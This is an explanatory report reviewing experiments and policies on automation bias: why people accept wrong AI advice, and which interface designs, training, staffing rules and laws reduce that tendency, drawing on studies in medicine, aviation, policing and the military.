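Suppose a nurse would spend 20 minutes to avoid a particular error, and the tool makes that error 5% of the time. A check that always catches the error is then worth up to one minute of the nurse's time. If the tool makes the error only 1% of the time, the check is worth up to 12 seconds. A safeguard for a very reliable tool therefore has to make checking extremely quick, or people will reasonably skip the check.

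Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze and was wrong on six of every 30. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. A written version of the route ("left, up, right, up") worked less well, because people had to trace it themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more money.

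The maze study is good evidence that explanations can work, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because a route drawn through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. A doctor who sees a heatmap over the lungs still has to read the X-ray to judge whether the patient has pneumonia. The researchers also made sure that every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, whereas a language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer. A closer equivalent in medicine would be a program that recommends a drug and displays the patient's recorded allergies beside it.

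### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one, the advice appeared only on request, and in another, after a delay. In the third, people gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their minds.

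According to Romeo and Conti, people who used forcing designs followed wrong advice less often than people who only saw an explanation or an estimate of the AI's uncertainty. But those users found the designs more demanding and liked them less. The designs most helped people who enjoy mentally demanding activities, so they may do less for operators inclined to skip checks.

Sources differ on whether forcing designs have a drawback when the AI is right. Romeo and Conti report that forcing and simpler designs performed similarly in those cases, while Vasconcelos and colleagues report that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. If the second finding is right, some of the benefit came from making people more sceptical in general rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

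Later experiments focused on whether people saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall, but the AI's wrong answers had more influence. When doctors answered first, some clung to their own answer after the AI disagreed, and others became too trusting after it agreed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors in either order.

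These results are less favourable than those of the original experiment, perhaps because Buçinca and colleagues recruited online workers. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that such workers may check advice less carefully than experts doing their own work. Writing down an answer also gives little protection if the person cannot check it afterwards. Holbrook's participants, who were working from memory, chose an answer before hearing from the robot but still often deferred to it.

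Unlike explanations, deciding before seeing the AI's output can reduce omission errors, because a radiologist who has already searched the whole scan is less likely to miss a tumour just because the software marked nothing. The disadvantage is that the AI cannot save any of the time an unaided reading takes, since the radiologist must finish that reading before seeing the AI's marks. Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, uses a compromise in which the software reviews what the clinician has entered and interrupts only for serious concerns.

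Cao and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment with 40 people that a shorter deadline for the final decision moved answers closer to the AI's suggestion, while more time with the problem beforehand made people trust their own judgement more. The effect varied by task, with people resisting the AI more on spatial reasoning than on estimating quantities. A hospital that makes doctors answer before seeing the AI's advice, but then gives them only seconds to reconsider, may therefore lose some of the benefit.

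### Withholding doubtful advice

A tool can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong, a design called selective prediction. Developers usually evaluate this design by simulation. They take the AI's answers for the cases it would handle and doctors' unaided answers for the rest, then calculate the combined accuracy. This method assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has withheld an answer will decide as if there were no AI.

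Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, who also ran the heatmap study, tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They recruited 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician chose treatments for three patients without AI and six with it. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and a patient could have any combination of these conditions. For three of the six patients, at least one score was misleading. One group of clinicians saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones.

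The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Misleading score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the misleading scores brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI, but missed treatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw them. For every 100 patients with one of these conditions, clinicians who saw the deferral message left about 11 more untreated than clinicians working without AI.

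Withholding the AI's prediction was no worse than showing misleading advice, but it was worse than having no AI. This matters because missing a case of respiratory failure can be more dangerous than treating a patient who doesn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues warn against treating selective prediction, in which the AI withholds some of its predictions, as a default safety mechanism.

Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition with the unaided decisions, not with the other AI conditions, so they did not test whether the rise from 50% to 55% could be due to chance. The cases without AI also always came first. Clinicians may have become less thorough as the survey went on, which could explain some of the later misses. No group did all nine cases without AI, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

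The test also favored selective prediction, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real tool would have to estimate which predictions are wrong without knowing the diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and still show some wrong ones.

### Why silence can look like reassurance

The clinicians had been told what the message meant. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. Here is how a clinician who knew this might still miss a case, using invented scores:

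1. A breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and 20 for COPD, and says that the model defers on pneumonia.
2. The high score brings heart failure to mind, and heart failure would explain the breathlessness.
3. No score points towards pneumonia. The clinician is used to alarms that sound when something is wrong, so the missing score feels like a sign that the software found nothing.
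4. The clinician treats the heart failure, stops looking for other causes and does not prescribe antibiotics.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may interpret a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, and that the conditions with visible scores may come to mind more easily. The experiment did not test either explanation. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, so some may simply have been less willing to treat when they felt unsure.

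It makes sense to be reassured when an ordinary alarm stays silent. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and an alarm stays silent for 8 of those 40 and for 36 of the other 60. Only 8 of the 44 patients with no alarm have pneumonia, or 18%, which is less than half the original 40%. But if a tool defers to the clinician equally often for patients with and without pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia after a deferral is still 40%. A clinician who treats the deferral like a silent alarm will underestimate the risk.

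The main problem may be that the AI withholds some scores while still showing others. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 study of a wildlife conservation task by Bondi and colleagues, in which deferral did reduce the harm from wrong AI answers. The AI in that study either showed or withheld a single answer, so there were no other scores to distract the user. A hospital could test a screen that hides all the scores until the clinician has assessed the condition on which the AI defers.

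Familiarity with decision-support tools may also help. Missed treatment rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI deferred among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. However, only 37 clinicians in the deferral group had used one, and experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

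### The effort of correcting the AI

People may leave an error alone because correcting it is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues described. They asked online participants in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Half the participants could reject a figure with a click, and the other half also had to enter the correct one.

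People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. They also rejected fewer right figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Making correction easier therefore reduced commission errors (accepting wrong figures) without making people more accurate.

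Whether it is worth making corrections easier depends on how often the tool is right and whether accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. If a tool is right 95% of the time, users have many more chances to reject right advice, and making corrections take slightly more effort might prevent more errors than it causes. But accepting wrong advice may do much more damage. Questioning an accurate cargo description in an intelligence report might waste an hour, while passing on a false one could start a confrontation at sea.

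An organisation could make accepting and rejecting advice equally easy. Many systems instead let a doctor accept a recommendation with one click but ask for a typed reason to override it. The reason may help later investigations, but Beck's experiment suggests that asking for it will discourage some justified overrides.

The type of error mattered more than the form. Participants caught about 82% of misspelled figures and 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, which a button cannot provide. People with a more favourable view of AI also missed more errors, though only 1,230 participants answered the questions about their attitudes.

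Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference, which seems to contradict the maze study. The bonus was only £0.75, and most participants could not expect to win it. They may also have already been trying as hard as they could.

### Uncertainty displays and links to sources

A tool can show how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage or a word such as "probable", so that the operator can concentrate on doubtful cases. This works only if the figures are accurate, meaning that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time. Even an accurate display gives no useful warning when a high-confidence answer is wrong. Among 1,000 answers correctly marked as 98% certain, about 20 will still be wrong, and the display will not distinguish them from the rest.

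Romeo and Conti note that several medical researchers recommend uncertainty displays, but the direct evidence in their review is limited and discouraging. Buçinca and colleagues included an uncertainty display in their study, and people who saw it or a plain explanation followed more wrong advice than people in the forcing conditions. In a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, and feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. Suspicion scores, however, may have helped the British mammogram readers dismiss false alarms.

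Combining several scores into one may hide uncertainty that would be useful to see. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people a dashboard for choosing job candidates. People checked less when it showed a single matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality. But their decisions were no worse, so less checking does not always lead to more errors.

Links to sources could reduce the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend. A link that opened a ship's manifest at the line describing the cargo would let an analyst check a chatbot's claim in seconds, but a link to a 60-page document would save much less effort. Links can also mislead, as some citations did in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. That experiment did not compare advice with and without citations, so it cannot show whether links reduce errors overall.

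### Designs that present counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues argue for two designs meant to make it harder to accept advice without thinking, but they do not test them. One, a Reflection Machine, asks the operator questions about the advice, such as whether another diagnosis would fit or which facts about the patient are unusual, without giving an answer of its own.

A second safeguard shows the operator reasons to doubt the advice, which philosophers call defeaters. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by noting that nobody has verified a building's record for ten years. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion. If the software diagnoses condition A from a scan, the screen might also show blood results more typical of condition B. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias because they put the contrary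 evidence in front of the operator. For a target like the school in Minab, however, an undercutting defeater might have been more useful, since an outdated record may be the only thing on the screen.

Counter-evidence could help even if it is often mistaken. In the invented example near the start, the tool was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Suppose a warning appears in 40 of those 50 and in 190 of the 950 cases where the tool is right. Only 17% of the warnings are justified. But if the person reviews just these 230 cases, rejecting 40% of the wrong advice and 4% of the right advice as before, she corrects 16 errors and adds about 8. That leaves about 42 errors, compared with 50 for the tool alone and 68 when she reviewed every case.

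That benefit depends on whether she keeps taking the warnings seriously when five in six are false, and operators often learn to ignore such alarms. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters could overload people or become a formality, and that answering a Reflection Machine's questions could also become a formality. They suggest varying the follow-up questions to keep people engaged. They also accept that these designs need time, which would make the designs little use to an officer with seconds to respond to a missile.

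Jovchevski and colleagues think Reflection Machines carry less risk of automation bias than ordinary advice, because a question cannot be wrong in the way a diagnosis can, but a question can still direct attention to the wrong place. If every question is about heart failure, a doctor may think less about pneumonia, much as the visible scores may have distracted clinicians in the deferral experiment. A defeater that comes from the same model as the advice may also miss the same things.

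A trial could give professionals the same mix of right and wrong advice, with and without counter-evidence, and run for several weeks to see whether they start to ignore the counter-evidence. The table compares the evidence for each design.

| Design | Evidence | Effect on errors from wrong advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Tested on 457 hospital clinicians | No clear reduction | No loss of accuracy when the AI was sound |
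| Explanations that expose mistakes | Tested on 731 online participants solving mazes | Fewer in the hardest mazes | Hard to build where no simple check exists |
| Deciding first and other cognitive forcing | Tested on 199 online participants, with smaller tests on doctors | Fewer than with simple explanations; mixed results among doctors | More time and effort, and possibly more right advice rejected |
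| Withholding doubtful advice | Tested on 259 hospital clinicians | Less unnecessary treatment, but no fewer missed cases | Some right advice hidden, and more missed cases than without AI |
| Making correction easier | Tested on 2,784 online participants | Fewer wrong figures accepted | More right figures rejected, with similar overall accuracy |
| Uncertainty displays | A few tests, mostly on non-professionals | Less effective than cognitive forcing in the one direct comparison | No warning of confident mistakes |
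| Links to sources | Indirect evidence from 46 doctors | Unknown overall; misleading citations can increase errors | Time to read the source |
| Reflection Machines and defeaters | Proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues, who did not test them | Unknown | Time, overload and false warnings |

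## Training, staffing and rules that have been tested

A hospital or army that buys finished software can rarely redesign the interface, but it can decide how to train operators, how many people check a decision and what rules to set. Training may teach general AI literacy (how AI works and where it tends to go wrong), warn operators that people follow tools too readily, or let them practise with a tool that fails. Literacy lessons are the easiest to deliver, but the evidence for them is weak.

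### General AI literacy

Reading about a chatbot's faults can make people more suspicious of its answers but no better at judging them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a text of about four minutes that also explained how it works, its main risks and how to use it well. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles and were shown ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

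| | Short introduction | Text on risks and use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 56% | 49% |
| Right answers rejected | 19% | 37% |

The fall in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the rise in the second probably was not. Students could not choose an answer after rejecting it, so each rejection of a right answer was an error. If they had behaved the same way with a tool that was right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 puzzles the longer text would have stopped them following about 4 wrong answers but made them reject about 168 more right ones. People would probably reject fewer answers from such a reliable tool, but the longer text could still cause more errors than it prevented.

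Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly better informed about its limits. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

A longer course that included practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils learned how language models fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. For half the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information.

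Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They accepted good prompts about as often as the other pupils did, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and the analysis left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop and then missed the test. The pupils who remained may have been more diligent.

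AI literacy may also raise confidence more than judgement. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated the most. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports that people who claimed more AI literacy were better at spotting AI-generated videos but overestimated their performance.

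Neither finding shows that teaching AI literacy causes overconfidence, because the researchers only measured literacy. People who tend to overrate themselves may overrate both their AI literacy and their test performance. The kind of familiarity may matter too. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a study in which general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI while AI literacy lowered it, and suggests that very heavy users may rely on AI too much.

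Studies of professionals don't settle whether AI literacy training helps. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, physicians who had completed 20 hours of training still did worse when given flawed advice. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, because the researchers compared cadets with civilians, not with untrained cadets.

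### Warnings about errors and bias

A warning is more specific than a literacy lesson, and one of the oldest tests found that warning students helped. Skitka and colleagues gave 144 students a version of the simulated flight task described earlier, again with six wrong instructions and six unannounced events. The students heard different things during training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
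|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 (43%) |

Telling people to check made no clear difference, but explaining the errors people make cut commission errors by a third. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect. No version of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because nothing on the screen prompts a check when the aid misses an event.

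*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested how to word a warning about AI errors. In the first experiment, 175 people classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased with help from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same type. People misclassified 13% of those ten samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read nothing about its accuracy.

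Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error, but their results did not differ significantly between the two ways of stating the same accuracy. Only the "20% wrong" group did clearly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. Unlike the text in the Estonian experiment, the warning did not make people reject good advice, perhaps because the right answer was easy to see and sceptical participants could check the advice against it.

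People who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They had noticed its errors but still followed more of them. In a later experiment, people who received a general warning did better than those who did not, but still made more errors than people working without AI.

These results fit a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Warnings can reduce commission errors, but an organisation that relies on warnings is still likely to see many of these errors.

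### Practice with a tool that fails

Trainees who miss a real fault because an alarm stayed silent may remember that experience better than a warning that the alarm can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During practice, half the students used an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the other half used one that made no mistakes.

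In the main session, the aid detected nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that it might fail, 80% also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The practised group also checked the system more often while everything seemed normal, making 19 information requests a minute compared with 14.

The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group overlooked. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others learned in training. In a hospital, that failure would have harmed a patient.

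The practice did not help the students with a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed the wrong advice had not looked at everything they needed to catch the mistake, but about a fifth had. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, where trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but paid no more attention when the aid was silent.

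People therefore seem to learn which function to distrust, which is consistent with Lee and See's account of trust. Operators need not distrust everything a tool does after one bad experience, but training has to include each important way the tool fails. A radiologist who practises only on false alarms may be no better at noticing cancers the software misses. The groups in these experiments were very small. The main session also followed training within hours, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

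### Accountability and a second person

An operator who expects to justify a decision may check it more carefully. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, except when the researchers had made them accountable.

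Telling airline pilots that they were accountable for how they used automation made no significant difference in a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable for this double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers told them. Such reminders may do little for professionals who already feel responsible, though they may help students who take part for course credit a lot.

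Paying people to be accurate also has a limited effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI model that was usually wrong. Payment raised AI users' accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI reached 27%.

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Prosecutors wrongly charged 736 people who ran British post offices after a faulty accounting system showed money missing. They were accountable for their branches' accounts, but that did not help them correct the software. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as automation bias by people who trusted the system over the evidence, and quote a researcher who blames management more than technology.

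Adding a colleague is another common remedy. In Skitka's training experiment, half the crews had a second student who was also responsible for monitoring the aid. These pairs made as many errors of each kind as students working alone. The second student was also solving multiplication problems, so the result may not apply to reviewers with nothing else to do, though many hospital and military reviewers do have other work.

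### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare two missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which offer similar levels of automation. In both, an operator can identify tracks manually, let the system identify them, or let it fire unless someone intervenes.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and default setting | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time | Navy doctrine favoured decisions by the crew, who could activate automatic functions separately |
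| Crew training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgement | Several qualified sailors helped identify a track, and a manual taught them that equipment could fail |
| Main accident | In 2003 Patriot misclassified two coalition aircraft, and three people died | In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misidentified Iran Air Flight 655, and nearly 300 people died |

Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kahn and colleagues, its operators had become biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified track. Changing the default setting alone would not have stopped those attacks, because the operator also had to be able and willing to disagree with the system.

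The Vincennes crew made the opposite error. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Teaching the crew to be more sceptical of the display would not have helped, and might have made the error more likely.

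Each accident fits the habits that Kahn and colleagues attribute to the service involved, but two cases are not enough to establish that those habits caused the accidents. The systems were used against different enemies, 15 years apart. Kahn and colleagues chose the systems partly because the accidents were notable, and they do not say how many correct decisions each service made. Part of their evidence about Navy training comes from a 1991 manual, written three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so the manual may reflect lessons from that accident.

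The comparison shows that an organisation can choose how much to rely on a given level of automation. To find out which choice produces fewer errors, the two services could run the same simulated attacks under each other's doctrine and count the friendly aircraft shot down and the enemy missiles let through.

Training also becomes outdated when the tool changes. Boeing introduced new flight-control software on the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to requalify operators after a major upgrade. This would be hard to do with chatbots, whose makers may release several new models a year, but a hospital could give staff a short test on the tasks they use the chatbot for.

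### Alerts and coaching in Kenyan clinics

Most training studies last a few hours, but a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health followed working clinicians for longer. Penda's review software, AI Consult, uses a language model and colour-codes its alerts. Green means it found no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before continuing.

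The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits. They found that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. The study found no clear difference in whether patients felt better afterwards. Penda and PATH, a health non-profit, planned a randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes.

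Alerts alone seem to have achieved little. The researchers counted visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, including those in the comparison group, where the software ran without displaying anything. At first the rate was similar in both groups. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the software, coached clinicians individually and tracked how they responded to alerts. The rate fell from more than a third to about a fifth among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at around 40% among those who did not.

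Penda did not randomly assign users to coaching, so part of the improvement may have come from growing familiarity with the alerts. The measure also counts a cleared red alert as a success whether the clinician corrected a real mistake or followed a mistaken alert. In the separate safety study of Kenyan clinics, more than half the harmful recommendations ended up in patients' records. A clinic that coaches staff to resolve alerts should therefore also check how often they rightly reject alerts.

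### Planting known errors

Airport security can measure that kind of refusal, and perhaps improve vigilance, with a technique called threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that it was a test, and if not, the screener learns of the miss immediately.

Planting images of weapons in airport screening addresses the tendency to overlook things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. These experiments support the principle behind planted images, but they did not measure whether the images help airport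 screeners find real weapons. That is hard to measure because real weapons are rare and nobody may notice the ones that get through.

The same method could work for decision-support tools. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice once in 1,000 cases, and a hospital plants an error in one case in 50. Operators would then see wrong advice about 20 times as often, which would give them a reason to keep checking. The hospital could also estimate how often they catch errors. If they caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. A hospital could not get this estimate from the few real errors it happens to discover.

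Planted errors carry risks. A hospital would have to remove every one before it affected a patient, and an army could not safely put a false target into a live operation. Operators might learn to recognise artificial errors and still miss real ones. They might also start rejecting good advice, so the hospital should also track how often they do this. Replaying old cases during a shift, including some that the tool actually got wrong, would avoid some of these problems.

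### What the law asks of operators

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this timetable and weakening the literacy duty. Employers would no longer have to ensure AI literacy. Governments and the Commission would encourage it instead. The duties for high-risk systems, originally due from August 2026, would start as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

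The main international text on training for military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and does not specify what the training should contain or how to test it.

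Rules on police use of facial recognition focus on the evidence officers need before they act. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested, Detroit agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. The AI Act similarly forbids police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match. It also requires two competent people to separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police.

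An invented example shows why Detroit's restriction on lineups makes sense. Suppose 30% of the people detectives choose from face searches are guilty. If phone records place 80% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent near the crime, someone placed there is about 94% likely to be guilty. But if witnesses pick out 80% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent, because the innocent also resemble the culprit, someone they pick is only about 36% likely to be guilty.

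| Rule | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that staff are AI-literate | Lessons by Puppart and Aru and Clerc and colleagues | No clear benefit from reading; better habits after a workshop with practice |
| Make operators aware of automation bias | Training by Skitka and colleagues | A third fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors |
| Have two people confirm a match | Two-person crews in the same experiment | No benefit, but the pairs worked together instead of checking separately |
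| Require evidence beyond a face match | No direct experiment | Logically sound, but many officers have ignored it |

Pairs working under the two-person rule could do better than Skitka's crews if the second person does not know the first person's answer, because earlier judgements swayed volunteers comparing faces in the study by Howard and colleagues. The passport-photo experiment suggested that trained specialists would also be a better choice than ordinary staff.

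None of these rules specifically requires practice with failures or planted errors. Regulators could reasonably hesitate to mandate methods tested only in such small trials, but they could still require organisations to measure whether their training works, since a certificate of attendance does not show that an operator can catch a wrong answer.

### Who carries out the rules

A rule also needs staff to implement it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. The Pentagon's 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort across many of its organisations. By February 2026, the department listed 378 uses of AI, while the responsible office had only three staff out of ten, according to Oliverio.

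The council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn from others while setting up its oversight. When GAO reported, the council still had no charter setting out who was responsible for what.

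A shortage of staff makes it less likely that anyone will compare training methods or pass on lessons from an incident like the one involving the Chinese ship. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also leaves less time for both, because it set new timelines for faster AI development. GAO's findings concern management, however, and do not show that vacant posts led an officer to accept a bad target. Filling all ten posts would not guarantee good training either, because individual parts of the department do much of the work.

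The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing shortage. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon assign someone to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation is still listed as open. That workforce may not include every analyst or officer who uses a chatbot, so even a complete list might not show how many operators need training.
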